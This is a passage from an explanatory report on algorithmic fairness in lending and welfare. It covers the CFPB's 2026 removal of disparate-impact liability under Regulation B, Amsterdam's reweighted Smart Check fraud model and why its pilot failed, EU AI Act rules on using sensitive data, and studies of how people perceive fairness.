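The rule deletes the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977, and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

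Lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that courts will reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

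The ban on disparate treatment remains, so a US lender generally can't set a different threshold for each race, however well such thresholds perform in experiments. But a personal lender like Upstart now faces less federal pressure to look for a model such as Model 2.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit, so a wrong flag harms them. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded sex, nationality and age. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

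Amsterdam measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. The share was almost twice as high for non-Western nationalities as for Western ones.

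This measure divides wrong flags by all applicants in a group, while the false positive rate divides them by only the applicants who did not deserve investigation. The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants in the data did not deserve investigation. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not deserve investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

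The city corrected the model by reweighting its training records. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. On test data, the difference between the two groups' false positive shares almost disappeared. The difference between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked, grew. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at assessing applications.

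In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real welfare applications through the reweighted model. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, reversing the original bias. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at finding applications with errors. The city stopped the pilot that November, having spent about €500,000, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

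The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the excess of flags, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. That 2.2-point gap would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from random variation alone. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't show that a modest one is real.

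The pilot also doesn't show how much the correction reduced performance. The city didn't run the original model alongside the reweighted one, so the drop could have come from the new weights, the threshold or a change in who applied. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own earlier analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

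An organisation needs data on the groups to detect or correct such gaps. European privacy law restricts the use of the most sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment to the Act extended this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Permission to use the data doesn't by itself make it lawful to apply a different threshold to each ethnic group.

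### What the public would accept

Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who opposed Smart Check from the start. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that adjusting the model's error rates would not have addressed.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked participants to choose between algorithms that predicted reoffending or skin cancer. Demographic parity matched most people's choices better than criteria based on error rates did. In the medical case, participants gave accuracy more weight relative to equality when the stakes were higher. A single trade-off between accuracy and equality is therefore unlikely to suit every decision.

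Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for granting bail. Each model equalised one property across racial groups and let another differ. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite. Because participants chose between kinds of equality, the study doesn't show how much overall accuracy people would give up for fairness. Even when most participants considered a model fair, they did not agree that it was preferable to a human judge.

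People who depend on a system may be harder to persuade than the general public. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a more recent study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and they still rejected the use of AI.
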